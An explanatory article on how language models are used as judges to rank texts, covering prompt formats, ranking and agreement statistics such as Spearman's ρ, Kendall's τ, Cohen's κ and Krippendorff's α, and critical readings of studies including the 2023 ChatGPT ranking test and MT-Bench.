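# Can language models rank texts the way people do, and how is the consistency of their rankings measured?

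## What a consistent ranking is and how two rankings are compared

A language model acts as a judge when someone asks it to score texts, choose between them or rank them by quality. The texts, called candidates, are most often answers that several models wrote to the same prompt. People use the judge's verdicts to compare those models or to train them.

The practice became common because most of what chat models write has no single correct answer. Software can score a translation by comparing it with translations that people wrote, and Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, note that such metrics work well when there are several references. The metrics fail on summaries and open conversation, where two good answers may share few words. People can judge these texts, but it takes time and money. Ji, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content*,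 tested whether ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat model, could do part of that work. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe model judges as widely deployed in production.

Using a language model to rank texts makes sense only if its ranking resembles the one people would give. The ranking also has to stay the same when the model repeats the task or the texts are presented differently. These are separate requirements, and researchers measure them with different statistics.

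### Three ways of asking

A pointwise prompt shows the judge one candidate and asks for a score, for example: *Score this answer from 1 to 5 for how well it follows the instruction. Reply with the number only.* The experimenter sends the prompt once per candidate and sorts the candidates by score. Ji and colleagues used a prompt much like this one.

A pairwise prompt shows the judge two candidates and asks it to choose: *Which answer serves the user better, A or B? Reply A, B or tie.* Prompts used in practice are longer. Haldar and Hockenmaier's prompt also tells the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers, which suggests that both tend to bias its choice.

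A listwise prompt shows everything at once: *Here are an instruction and five answers. Rank the answers from best to worst and return their numbers.*

Ranking five candidates takes five pointwise calls or one listwise call, but ten pairwise calls, or twenty if each pair appears in both orders. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, nonetheless favour pairs because each judgment is simpler, the prompt stays short, and there are well-understood methods for combining the results. The simplest of these methods counts how many comparisons each candidate won. The paper covers the ranking of households for housing aid and of patients in emergency departments, not of texts, but the reasons for favouring pairs also apply to texts.

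The format also limits which faults can appear. Pointwise scores cannot form a cycle of preferences, because they are numbers, and a candidate scored alone cannot gain from its position in the prompt. Pointwise scoring does produce ties, because there are only five possible scores for five answers. A single listwise reply is already an order, so it cannot contradict itself, but five answers can be presented in 120 different orders, and the judge may return a different ranking for each. Pairwise verdicts are open to every fault discussed below.

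### Four meanings of "consistent"

**Human agreement** is how closely a judge's verdicts match those of people on the same candidates. People disagree with one another, and Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks have no data on whether human raters would give the same verdicts on a second reading. They cite an earlier survey of 135 papers on generated text, only 18% of which analyzed agreement between raters. It is therefore unclear how closely a judge could reasonably be expected to match people.

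**Repeat consistency** is how often a judge gives the same verdict when the same prompt is run again under the same settings. Verdicts can vary because chat models normally pick each word partly at random, and a different word early in the reply can lead to a different verdict at the end. Repeat consistency is also called test-retest reliability or intra-rater reliability, as distinct from inter-rater reliability, which is agreement between different raters. A later section uses the flip rate, the share of repeated trials that differ from the judge's most common verdict.

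**Order consistency** is the degree to which a verdict stays the same when the order of the candidates changes. To test it on a pair, researchers show the judge A then B, then B then A, and check whether the same answer wins. Norman and colleagues report the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap. They separately report position bias, which is how far the first-shown answer's share of wins is from 50% when every pair appears in both orders. One figure does not determine the other. Suppose a judge always picks the first-shown answer on half the pairs and always picks the second-shown answer on the other half, in both orders and regardless of what the answers are. Its verdict changes on every swap, but its position bias is zero because first-shown answers win half the time overall.

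A set of verdicts is **transitive** if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. If C beats A instead, the three verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking can match all three. The coefficient of consistency ζ converts the number of three-item cycles into a score between 0 and 1.

A judge can pass any of these tests and fail another. Suppose people rank three answers A, B, C. Five imaginary judges then compare the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, with no ties allowed.

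| How the judge decides | Matches people | Same verdict on a repeat | Same winner after a swap | Free of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks whichever answer comes first | 50% | 100% | 0% | depends on the layout |
| Picks the longer answer (C is longest, A shortest) | 0% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Draws a random order for each run and follows it throughout | 50% on average | 50% on average | 100% within a run | yes |
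| Always puts A over B, B over C, C over A | 67% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Matches people, except for a random error on one verdict in five | 80% | 68% | 68% | not always |

Pokharel and colleagues use the random order and the fixed cycle to make the narrower point that transitivity within a run and stability across runs are independent. A judge can have either one and completely lack the other.

Norman and colleagues worry most about a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first, because they find that many validation studies still report only repeat consistency. Such a judge gives the same verdict every time a prompt is repeated, without comparing the answers. Its apparent preferences depend on the order in which the experimenter presents them. If the prompts show A before B, B before C and A before C, its verdicts form a consistent ranking, which agrees with people every time if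 they also rank the answers A, B, C. If C is shown before A instead, the same judge produces a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This problem can arise with real data. In RewardBench, a benchmark of paired better and worse answers, the correct answer always comes first, so Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the positions before they ran their judges.

The judge in the last row has no bias, only noise. Two of its runs agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which gives 68%. The swap test also gives 68%, because swapping the answers reruns the comparison. A researcher who saw only the swap result might blame position for changes that would have happened anyway, so a swap test needs to be compared with a plain repeat. Noise alone also produces cycles 16% of the time when this judge compares each pair of the three answers once.

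If people agree on a single order and a judge matches it on every verdict, in every run and every layout, then the judge is also stable, unaffected by position and transitive, so it has all four properties. No real judge comes close to this, so each property has to be measured separately.

### Comparing two orders of the same answers

Three measures are commonly used to compare two full rankings of the same candidates, wherever the rankings come from. Ji and colleagues compared ChatGPT's ranking with a human one, while Pokharel and colleagues compared two runs of the same model to assess its repeat consistency.

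Spearman's ρ works from how far each candidate has moved. For each one, take the difference d between its place in the first ranking and its place in the second, square it, and add up the squares. With n candidates and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. A value of 0 means that texts placed higher in one ranking tend to be neither higher nor lower in the other.

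Kendall's τ works from pairs. Two candidates form a concordant pair if both rankings put them in the same order, and a discordant pair if not:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ also runs from −1 to 1. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.80 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

The top-1 rate is simpler still. It is the share of prompts on which the judge and the people put the same candidate first.

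Suppose people rank five answers A B C D E, and a judge returns B A C D E. Only A and B have moved, by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. One of the ten pairs is discordant, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Both values are high, even though the judge missed the best answer. Now suppose the judge returns A E D C B, which puts the best answer first but reverses the order of the other four. The rank differences for A to E are 0, 3, 1, −1 and −3, whose squares add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. The four pairs that include A are concordant and the other six are discordant, so τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.20.

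| Judge's order | Σd² | Discordant pairs | ρ | τ | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | hit |
| B A C D E | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | miss |
| A B C E D | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | hit |
| B C D E A | 20 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.20 | miss |
| A E D C B | 20 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.20 | hit |
| E D C B A | 40 | 10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | miss |

Both ρ and τ penalize a swap at the top of the list as much as a swap at the bottom. This is a drawback when the ranking is used to pick one answer to show a user, but not when every pair in the ranking will become a training example.

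The orders B C D E A and A E D C B have the same ρ, but τ is positive for the first and negative for the second. In the first, the judge has B, C, D and E in the right sequence and makes one large error, putting A last instead of first. Because ρ squares the distances, that single long move lowers ρ as much as the near-total reversal in the second order. Neither measure is wrong, but they weigh one large error against many small ones differently, so a ρ reported in one paper cannot be compared directly with a τ reported in another.

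With only five candidates, a judge can also score well by chance. Five of the 120 possible orders have a ρ of 0.90 or more, so a judge that ordered the answers at random would reach that level on about 4% of prompts, and it would pick the top answer correctly on 20%. A result on one prompt means very little, so experimenters average over hundreds.

**Ties.** The formulas above assume that no two candidates tie. Pointwise judges often give several candidates the same score, and averaging several people's ranks can also create ties in the human ranking. For example, a judge might score A, B, C and D at 4 and E at 2.

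The usual way to compute ρ with ties is to give each of the four tied answers the average of the places they occupy, 2.5, and then compute the ordinary correlation between the two sets of places, which is 0.71. The short formula with Σd² gives 0.75, but that formula is incorrect when there are ties.

For τ, a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The judge has four concordant pairs, none discordant and six tied, so the formula above gives 4/10 = 0.40. A common variant, τ-b, adjusts for ties by dividing instead by the square root of (all pairs − pairs tied in the first ranking) × (all pairs − pairs tied in the second). Here τ-b is 4/√(10 × 4) = 0.63. The same verdicts therefore give 0.40 or 0.63 depending on which version is used, and papers do not always state this.

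The top-1 rate has no standard rule for ties. The judge tied A with three other answers for first place. An experimenter can count this as a hit, count it as a miss, or pick one of the four at random, which gives a hit a quarter of the time. Counting every such tie as a hit rewards a judge for failing to distinguish between answers, since a judge that scored every answer 4 would never miss. ρ and τ-b are undefined for that judge because both formulas give zero divided by zero.

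### Agreement beyond chance

Pairwise verdicts are labels rather than rankings, and the obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters gave the same label. Its weakness is that raters who pay no attention to the texts also agree some of the time. Cohen's κ subtracts that part:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater chose each answer as often as they actually did (the first answer 70% of the time, say) but without regard to the texts. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

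Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80 of 100 pairs of answers. If both choose the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so κ = (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. If both choose the first answer 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18, or about −0.11.

The figure is negative despite 80% agreement because the raters never agreed on when to choose the second answer. Each chose it ten times, always on a pair where the other chose the first, so all 80 agreements were on the first answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier give a more extreme example, in which one of two labels turns up 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so two raters who agree on 90% of items have done worse than chance.

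Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. If the raters may also answer "tie" and use all three labels equally often, chance agreement falls to a third, and 80% raw agreement gives κ = 0.70. When two raters use each label at the same rate as each other, chance agreement is lowest if the labels are balanced. Norman and colleagues write at one point that balanced labels raise chance agreement, which is inconsistent with their own formula.

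This makes κ hard to compare across datasets. A low value can come from poor judgment or from a lopsided set of labels, and no single cut-off suits every case. In pairwise tests, an easy partial remedy is to randomise which answer comes first, so that the better one appears in each position about equally often. The correction for chance then lowers a good judge's score only a little, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero.

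Krippendorff's α carries the same idea to any number of raters, to incomplete data and to labels that have an order. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two verdicts on the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool. α pools all the verdicts and treats the raters as interchangeable, whereas κ takes into account how often each rater gives each verdict. α suits repeat consistency well because each run of a judge can count as one rater. Haldar and Hockenmaier use it this way and take 0.8 as the accepted threshold for good agreement.

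The result then depends on how disagreements are counted. The nominal version counts a match as 0 and any mismatch as 1. The ordinal version counts a mismatch as larger when the two verdicts are further apart on the scale. It takes all the verdicts given, adds up those that fall between the two values and half of those at each value, and squares the total.

An example shows how nominal and ordinal α differ. A judge compares four pairs of answers in three separate runs, with "first", "tie" and "second" as possible verdicts. It gives "first" all three times for one pair, "tie" all three times for another and "second" all three times for a third. For the last pair, its verdicts are "first", "first" and "tie". Each pair of answers has three verdicts, which can be compared in three ways, so there are 12 comparisons in total. Two of them show disagreement, so the nominal Dₒ is 2/12, or 0.17. Pooling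 all twelve verdicts gives 66 comparisons, of which 47 show disagreement, so Dₑ is 0.71 and α is 0.77. If the "tie" for the last pair were "second" instead, the nominal α would still be 0.77, even though "second" is further from "first" than "tie" is. The ordinal α would fall from 0.85 to 0.59.

This is why Haldar and Hockenmaier use the ordinal version of α for 1-to-5 ratings and for verdicts that include a tie, and the nominal version for yes-or-no labels. For the same reason, an α reported without its distance function is incomplete.

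Neither statistic can detect a judge's bias toward one position if the test never changes the order of the answers. If the judge always picks the first answer, the observed and expected disagreement between runs are both zero, so α is again zero divided by zero. If it picks the second answer for a few pairs, and those pairs are the same in every run, α is 1, which indicates perfect agreement.

### From comparisons to scores

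A ranking of many candidates often starts as a heap of pairwise verdicts, some of them contradictory. The usual way to turn these into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each candidate i one hidden score sᵢ and assumes that only the difference between scores matters:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the stronger candidate 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most likely. The model can handle a good deal of noise, since it gives the weaker candidate some chance of winning. But it can't represent a stable cycle, because if A is more likely than not to beat B, and B to beat C, the formula makes A the favourite against C. If a judge always puts A over B, B over C and C over A, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance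 for each pair, even though the judge's verdicts never vary.

Developers commonly use the same formula to train a reward model, which gives a score to any answer to a prompt. The training data are pairs of answers in which a person or a judge has marked the better one. The reward model scores both answers, and the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the marked answer wins. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of that probability. A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 if the marked answer scores higher and 1.31 if it scores lower, so training pushes the scores of marked answers up and the others down. Developers then train a second model, the one users will talk to, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Ji and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT could supply the first batch of preference labels, or could replace the reward model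 and score answers directly. They warned that a model trained in the second way might never surpass ChatGPT, because it would keep fitting ChatGPT's preferences. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number, so its rankings contain no cycles even if the labels did. Contradictory labels still affect the scores during training, and move three answers in a cycle towards the same score.

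## The 2023 test of ChatGPT on five answers at a time

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Ji and colleagues at Beike, a Chinese property company, tested whether it could rank answers the way people do. Earlier studies had mostly asked ChatGPT to evaluate one text at a time. Ji and colleagues gave five models the same 3,000 Chinese prompts, had people rank the five answers to each prompt, and then had ChatGPT rank them.

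The five models differed widely in ability. Two were OpenAI models, ChatGPT and the closely related text-davinci-003. Two were versions of Bloomz, an openly available model, with 176 billion and 7.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The fifth was InstrLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model that the authors had trained.

The human rankings came from 129 of the authors' colleagues. Three people ranked each set of answers independently, and the authors averaged the three rankings into one. Thirty experienced software developers ranked the answers to the programming prompts.

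Under the pointwise prompt, ChatGPT had to score each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 for any answer that did not meet the requirements of the instruction. Under the listwise prompt, it had to order all five answers by quality. The prompts therefore differ in both format and criterion, since the first is about following the instruction and the second is about quality in general. Either difference could explain a gap in the results.

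### Results by category

In the table below, "language tasks" are conventional exercises, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Generation" means writing a text on request, such as an article or an interview.

| Category | Prompts | ρ, pointwise | ρ, listwise | Top-1, pointwise | Top-1, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 600 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
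| Brainstorming | 611 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Generation | 605 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Open questions | 584 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Maths | 106 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Code | 494 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| All | 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Ordering the answers at random would give an average ρ of 0 and a top-1 rate of 0.20, and ChatGPT did better than that throughout. It agreed with people most on brainstorming and generation. Ji and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker results elsewhere. The other prompts were hard for all five models, so the answers were often poor and hard to rank. Judging the answers also takes knowledge and reasoning, and they suspect that ChatGPT could not check whether code ran or a calculation was right. The maths figures are the least certain because they come from 106 prompts, which gives the top-1 rate a standard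 error of about five percentage points.

The prompt barely changed the overall ρ, but the top-1 rate was nearly twice as high with pointwise scores. On language tasks, maths and code, the listwise prompt had the higher ρ but the lower top-1 rate.

### How a fair ranking can miss the best answer

The gap between how well ChatGPT's rankings correlated with people's and how often it picked their favourite answer is widest for generation. With the listwise prompt, ρ was 0.62, but ChatGPT ranked people's favourite first on only 158 of the 605 prompts, compared with about 121 expected from random guessing.

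These figures are compatible if ChatGPT could tell good answers from bad ones but not the best from the other good ones. A judge that always placed three decent answers above two poor ones, but ordered each group at random, would average a ρ of 0.75 and find the best answer only a third of the time. A judge that could pick out only the worst answer, and ordered the other four at random, would average a ρ of 0.50 and a top-1 rate of 0.25. ChatGPT's ρ on generation is midway between the two judges' averages, and its top-1 rate is close to the second judge's.

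The average scores that ChatGPT gave each model show the same grouping. InstrLLM scored about the same as text-davinci-003, ChatGPT scored a little higher than both, and the two Bloomz models scored far lower. People also put ChatGPT first, but well ahead of text-davinci-003. Ji and colleagues take this difference as a sign that ChatGPT overlooks details such as factual accuracy. They do not connect it with the low top-1 rate, so that connection is an inference.

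Later experiments support it. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers of similar quality to each of 5,000 prompts. Excluding ties, GPT-5 gave the better answer the higher score in 68% of pairs. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set raised that figure to 88% and the correlation with the reference scores from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 had become no better at separating the good answers. It picked the best of the original four 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The Bloomz answers may have raised ChatGPT's ρ in the same way. Two rankings can also be similar overall but have different top answers. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges ranked the same answers under two prompts that differed only in a cosmetic ordering choice. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.65 to 0.85, but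 the top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Ji and colleagues attribute the lower listwise ρ on brainstorming, generation and open questions to truncation. Five answers in one prompt could exceed the length that ChatGPT accepted, and the excess was lost. This is plausible for generation, where the answers are long and ρ fell from 0.80 to 0.62. A reader can tell from half an article whether the writing is fluent, but perhaps not which of two fluent articles is better. However, truncation should lower both ρ and the top-1 rate, so it does not explain why ρ rose and the top-1 rate fell on language tasks, maths and code. It also does not easily explain brainstorming, where the top-1 rate dropped from 0.82 to 0.38 and ρ hardly changed.

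The order of the answers may have contributed too. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), two models that ranked a shuffled set of humorous texts in one reply put the first text last in 39% and 67% of cases. If ChatGPT had a weaker form of this bias, and the strongest model's answer always came first in the list, ChatGPT would have ranked the best answer too low and kept the others in order. Moving the best of five answers to third place still gives a ρ of 0.70. Ji and colleagues do not report the order in which they listed the answers.

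### Whether ties inflated the pointwise top-1 rate

With only five possible scores, most prompts probably produced ties. Ji and colleagues do not say how they handled them, and the top-1 rate depends heavily on this. Suppose exactly two answers shared the top score on every prompt, and a hit was counted whenever the people's favourite was one of them. Picking one of the two at random instead would lower the pointwise rate from 0.68 to 0.34, almost the same as the listwise rate of 0.35. The counting rule could therefore account for the whole advantage of pointwise scoring, though nothing in the paper shows that it did.

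Every published top-1 rate corresponds to a whole number of prompts, such as 451 of 605 for pointwise generation, so the authors did not give partial credit for ties. They may have accepted any of the tied answers, picked one at random, or let their software take whichever came first in the file. Taking the first would also raise the rate if ChatGPT's answers, which people liked best on average, always came first.

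A lenient rule would also help explain the odd pattern on maths and code. Under the pointwise prompt, ChatGPT had to give a 1 to any answer that failed the instruction, and on a hard problem all five might fail. The rule would count five equal scores as a hit, but ρ is undefined when all the scores are equal, and the average ρ would fall if these cases were recorded as zero.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, show how much the treatment of ties can change measured agreement. They had language models score the answers in each pair from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised its agreement to 92.6%.

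A longer scale doesn't reliably reduce ties. Landesberg allowed scores from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about twenty values and tied 67% of pairs. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. Landesberg picks at random among tied answers, and Wang and colleagues award half a point for a tie. Because both state these rules, their results are easier to interpret than the 0.68 from 2023.

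### ChatGPT as judge of its own answers

One of the five answers that ChatGPT ranked was always its own. A model that favours its own style will agree with people whenever they prefer its answers, even if it ignores quality. People gave ChatGPT the highest average score in all six categories, so a rule that always put ChatGPT first would probably have beaten the 0.20 expected from guessing, perhaps by a wide margin. Ji and colleagues do not report how often people ranked ChatGPT first, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.68 such a rule would have achieved.

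Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT did not strongly prefer its own answers. Self-preference should widen the gap between ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, but the gap was smaller in ChatGPT's scores than in people's. And if most of the people's favourites on generation prompts were ChatGPT's answers, a listwise top-1 rate of 0.26 means that ChatGPT often did not rank its own answer first. However, text-davinci-003 is closely related to ChatGPT, so a preference for familiar writing could have raised both models' scores.

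Hiding the models' names did not stop them from favouring their own answers in *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where six OpenAI and Anthropic models ranked shuffled answers that included their own. The places they gave themselves matched human judgment only weakly. Combining all six rankings into one reduced the bias. The study took its human rankings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built from people's votes, which reflects how people rank the models in general, not how they would rank those particular answers. A cleaner test would have an outside judge rank the same sets, or have ChatGPT rank them with its own answer left out.

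InstrLLM's human rankings raise a similar question, because the people who ranked its answers worked at the company that built it. The paper doesn't indicate whether they knew which model wrote each answer.

### No repeats and no human baseline

Ji and colleagues report no repeated runs and no reshuffled lists. Their experiment therefore measures how closely ChatGPT's rankings agree with people's, but not whether ChatGPT would rank the same five answers the same way if asked again or if shown them in a different order.

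They also had three human rankings of every set but did not publish how well these agreed with one another, so a ρ of 0.53 could be poor or about as close as one person's ranking comes to another's. Averaging also complicates the comparison, because individual quirks partly cancel out, making the average steadier than any one person's ranking. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge's scores matched the average of 16 experts (τ = 0.61) better than the experts matched each other. ChatGPT's agreement with an average of three people may likewise overstate how well it would match any one of them.

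### Using the rankings for training

The authors thought the agreement was good enough for ChatGPT to help train other models. They suggested it could supply labels for a reward model, serve as the reward itself, or show which kinds of prompt a model handles badly so that developers could work on those. A later method, in *Are You Sure?* (2024), builds preference data by having a model rank several answers to each prompt more than once.

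Ranking five answers produces ten training pairs. If ChatGPT could tell three good answers from two poor ones but do little more, six of the ten labels would be reliable. The other four, including those for all three pairs of good answers, would be close to random. Such labels could teach a reward model to penalise bad answers, which is useful early in training, but they would do little to improve a model that already writes well.

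This is relevant to the paper's caveat that a model trained with ChatGPT as its reward might never surpass ChatGPT. If a judge cannot distinguish a very good answer from a better one, its rankings won't train the model to produce the better one. Still, a judge could in principle help a model write better than the judge does, because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one.

### Later tests with human rankings

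OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times since 2023, and current models accept far longer prompts, so the figures above are not evidence of how well today's judges rank texts. Few later studies have compared a judge's ordering of a whole list with people's orderings.

Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, provide the human baseline that the Beike study lacks. Five counsellors and four OpenAI models ranked subject lines that eleven models had written for 23 counselling emails. On average, a model agreed with a counsellor about as well as another counsellor did, with a τ of 0.54 in both cases. But Steigerwald and Albrecht had first dropped 116 of the 253 subject lines, because fewer than six of the nine assessors agreed on whether they were good, fair or poor. That probably raised both figures, and it removed the subject lines on which people and models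 were most likely to disagree.

The closest successor to the listwise test gave a much worse result. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 13 people rank four answers to each of 96 prompts, taking into account how well each answer suited a described user. DeepSeek V4 Pro picked the same best answer as they did 24.4% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. It put 53.7% of pairs in the same order as people did, equivalent to a τ of about 0.07. Judges from the Qwen and GLM families did about as badly on a subset of 32 prompts.

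This does not mean that judges have got worse since 2023, because the spread of quality among the candidates can affect a result like this as much as the choice of judge does. All four answers came from versions of one small model that differed only in their training labels, so none was obviously weak. People hardly agreed on them either. On the 20 prompts that more than one person ranked, two people chose the same best answer 33% of the time and agreed on 48.4% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

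It is also still unclear whether to score texts singly or together, at least when judging how relevant search results are to a query. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025), labelling the whole list at once matched human labels better than labelling one document at a time. In *Likert or Not* (2025), scoring documents singly on an 11-level scale was competitive with listwise ranking. Comparing only two answers at a time does not guarantee close agreement with people either. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), the median κ between five recent judges and human votes was 0.22.

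## How often judges agree with human votes on pairs of answers

The Beike experiment compared rankings of whole lists, but most comparisons between judges and people use pairs. A voter can read two answers quickly, and researchers can check each vote against a judge's verdict. Much of this work uses MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published with about 3,000 human votes in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

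### The MT-Bench votes

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up, such as rewriting the first answer so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant, to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, voted on the answers and earned $20 for judging 20 questions. They saw two answers from unnamed models and chose the better one or called a tie, first for the opening question and then for the follow-up. For some questions, such as those on maths, they could also read a reference solution.

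GPT-4 judged the same pairs in both orders. An answer that won both times counted as the winner, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

| Who is compared | Opening question, with ties | Opening question, without ties | Follow-up, with ties | Follow-up, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| Two raters choosing at random | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

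The paper's best-known claim is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, and as often as they agree with each other. That claim is based on the columns that exclude every comparison in which either side gave a tie. For GPT-4 on the opening questions, this leaves 859 of 1,343 comparisons.

Leaving out ties inflates the agreement score of a judge that often fails to reach a verdict, because the pairs it finds hardest are not counted. Zheng and colleagues also tested judges on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. With ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 64% of the time and the weaker GPT-3.5 54%. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 83%. The gap shrank from ten points to four, largely because GPT-3.5 gave fewer clear verdicts. Leaving out ties also closed a gap on MT-Bench between two ways of using GPT-4 as a judge. When GPT-4 scored answers one at a time and the scores were turned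 into verdicts, its agreement on the opening questions was 60% with ties, compared with 66% when it compared pairs. Without ties, both methods reached 85%.

The voting page may also have raised the figures. Whenever a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the page showed GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. Voters said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The paper doesn't say whether the agreement figures use the votes from before or after this step. If 34% of disagreements became agreements, an original figure of 77% would rise to 85%.

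Agreement also depended on how much the models that wrote the answers differed in ability. Without ties, it rose from about 70% for closely matched models to almost 100% for very unequal ones. The 85% is therefore partly due to the wide spread in ability among the six models, and a wide spread may also have raised ChatGPT's ρ in the Beike test.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench. The oldest was Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study collected about 541,000 judgments, many of them from repeating runs and swapping the order of the answers. The agreement test used one verdict per pair, at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next word.

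The study used three benchmarks. The 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench are labelled with people's preferences. The 350 pairs from JudgeBench are labelled with which answer is objectively correct. The 2,981 pairs from RewardBench each contain a chosen and a rejected answer.

To keep the judges comparable, Norman and colleagues restricted the reasoning that many recent models write before they reply. They turned it off for most of these models and capped it at 128 tokens (word fragments) for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their configuration table lists no restriction for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B, although both are reasoning models. The results therefore don't show how well most of these judges would do with full reasoning.

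The table gives eight of the 21 judges, ranked by κ on each benchmark.

| Judge | MT-Bench raw agreement | MT-Bench κ (rank) | JudgeBench raw agreement | JudgeBench κ (rank) | RewardBench κ (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 (1) | 0.964 | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 (2) | 0.956 | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.845 | 0.486 (3) | 0.791 | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
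| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 (5) | 0.664 | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 (7) | 0.812 | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 (8) | 0.667 | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 (17) | 0.868 | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 (21) | 0.696 | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges have raw agreement with human votes between 0.79 and 0.85, and κ between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges pick the correct answer, κ ranges from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 match people's preferences almost equally well, but Llama is only somewhat better than guessing at picking the correct answer, while Opus is nearly always right.

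### How much of the gap is due to chance

On MT-Bench, κ is 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are because it includes matches that happen by chance. But the two figures also seem to cover different pairs of answers.

Raw agreement in the study leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ seems to include them. The paper doesn't state this outright, but it describes MT-Bench as having three balanced labels and a chance agreement of about one third, which makes sense only if ties are counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's published κ of 0.511 also suggests this, because its raw agreement of 0.849 would give a κ of 0.70 on two balanced labels.

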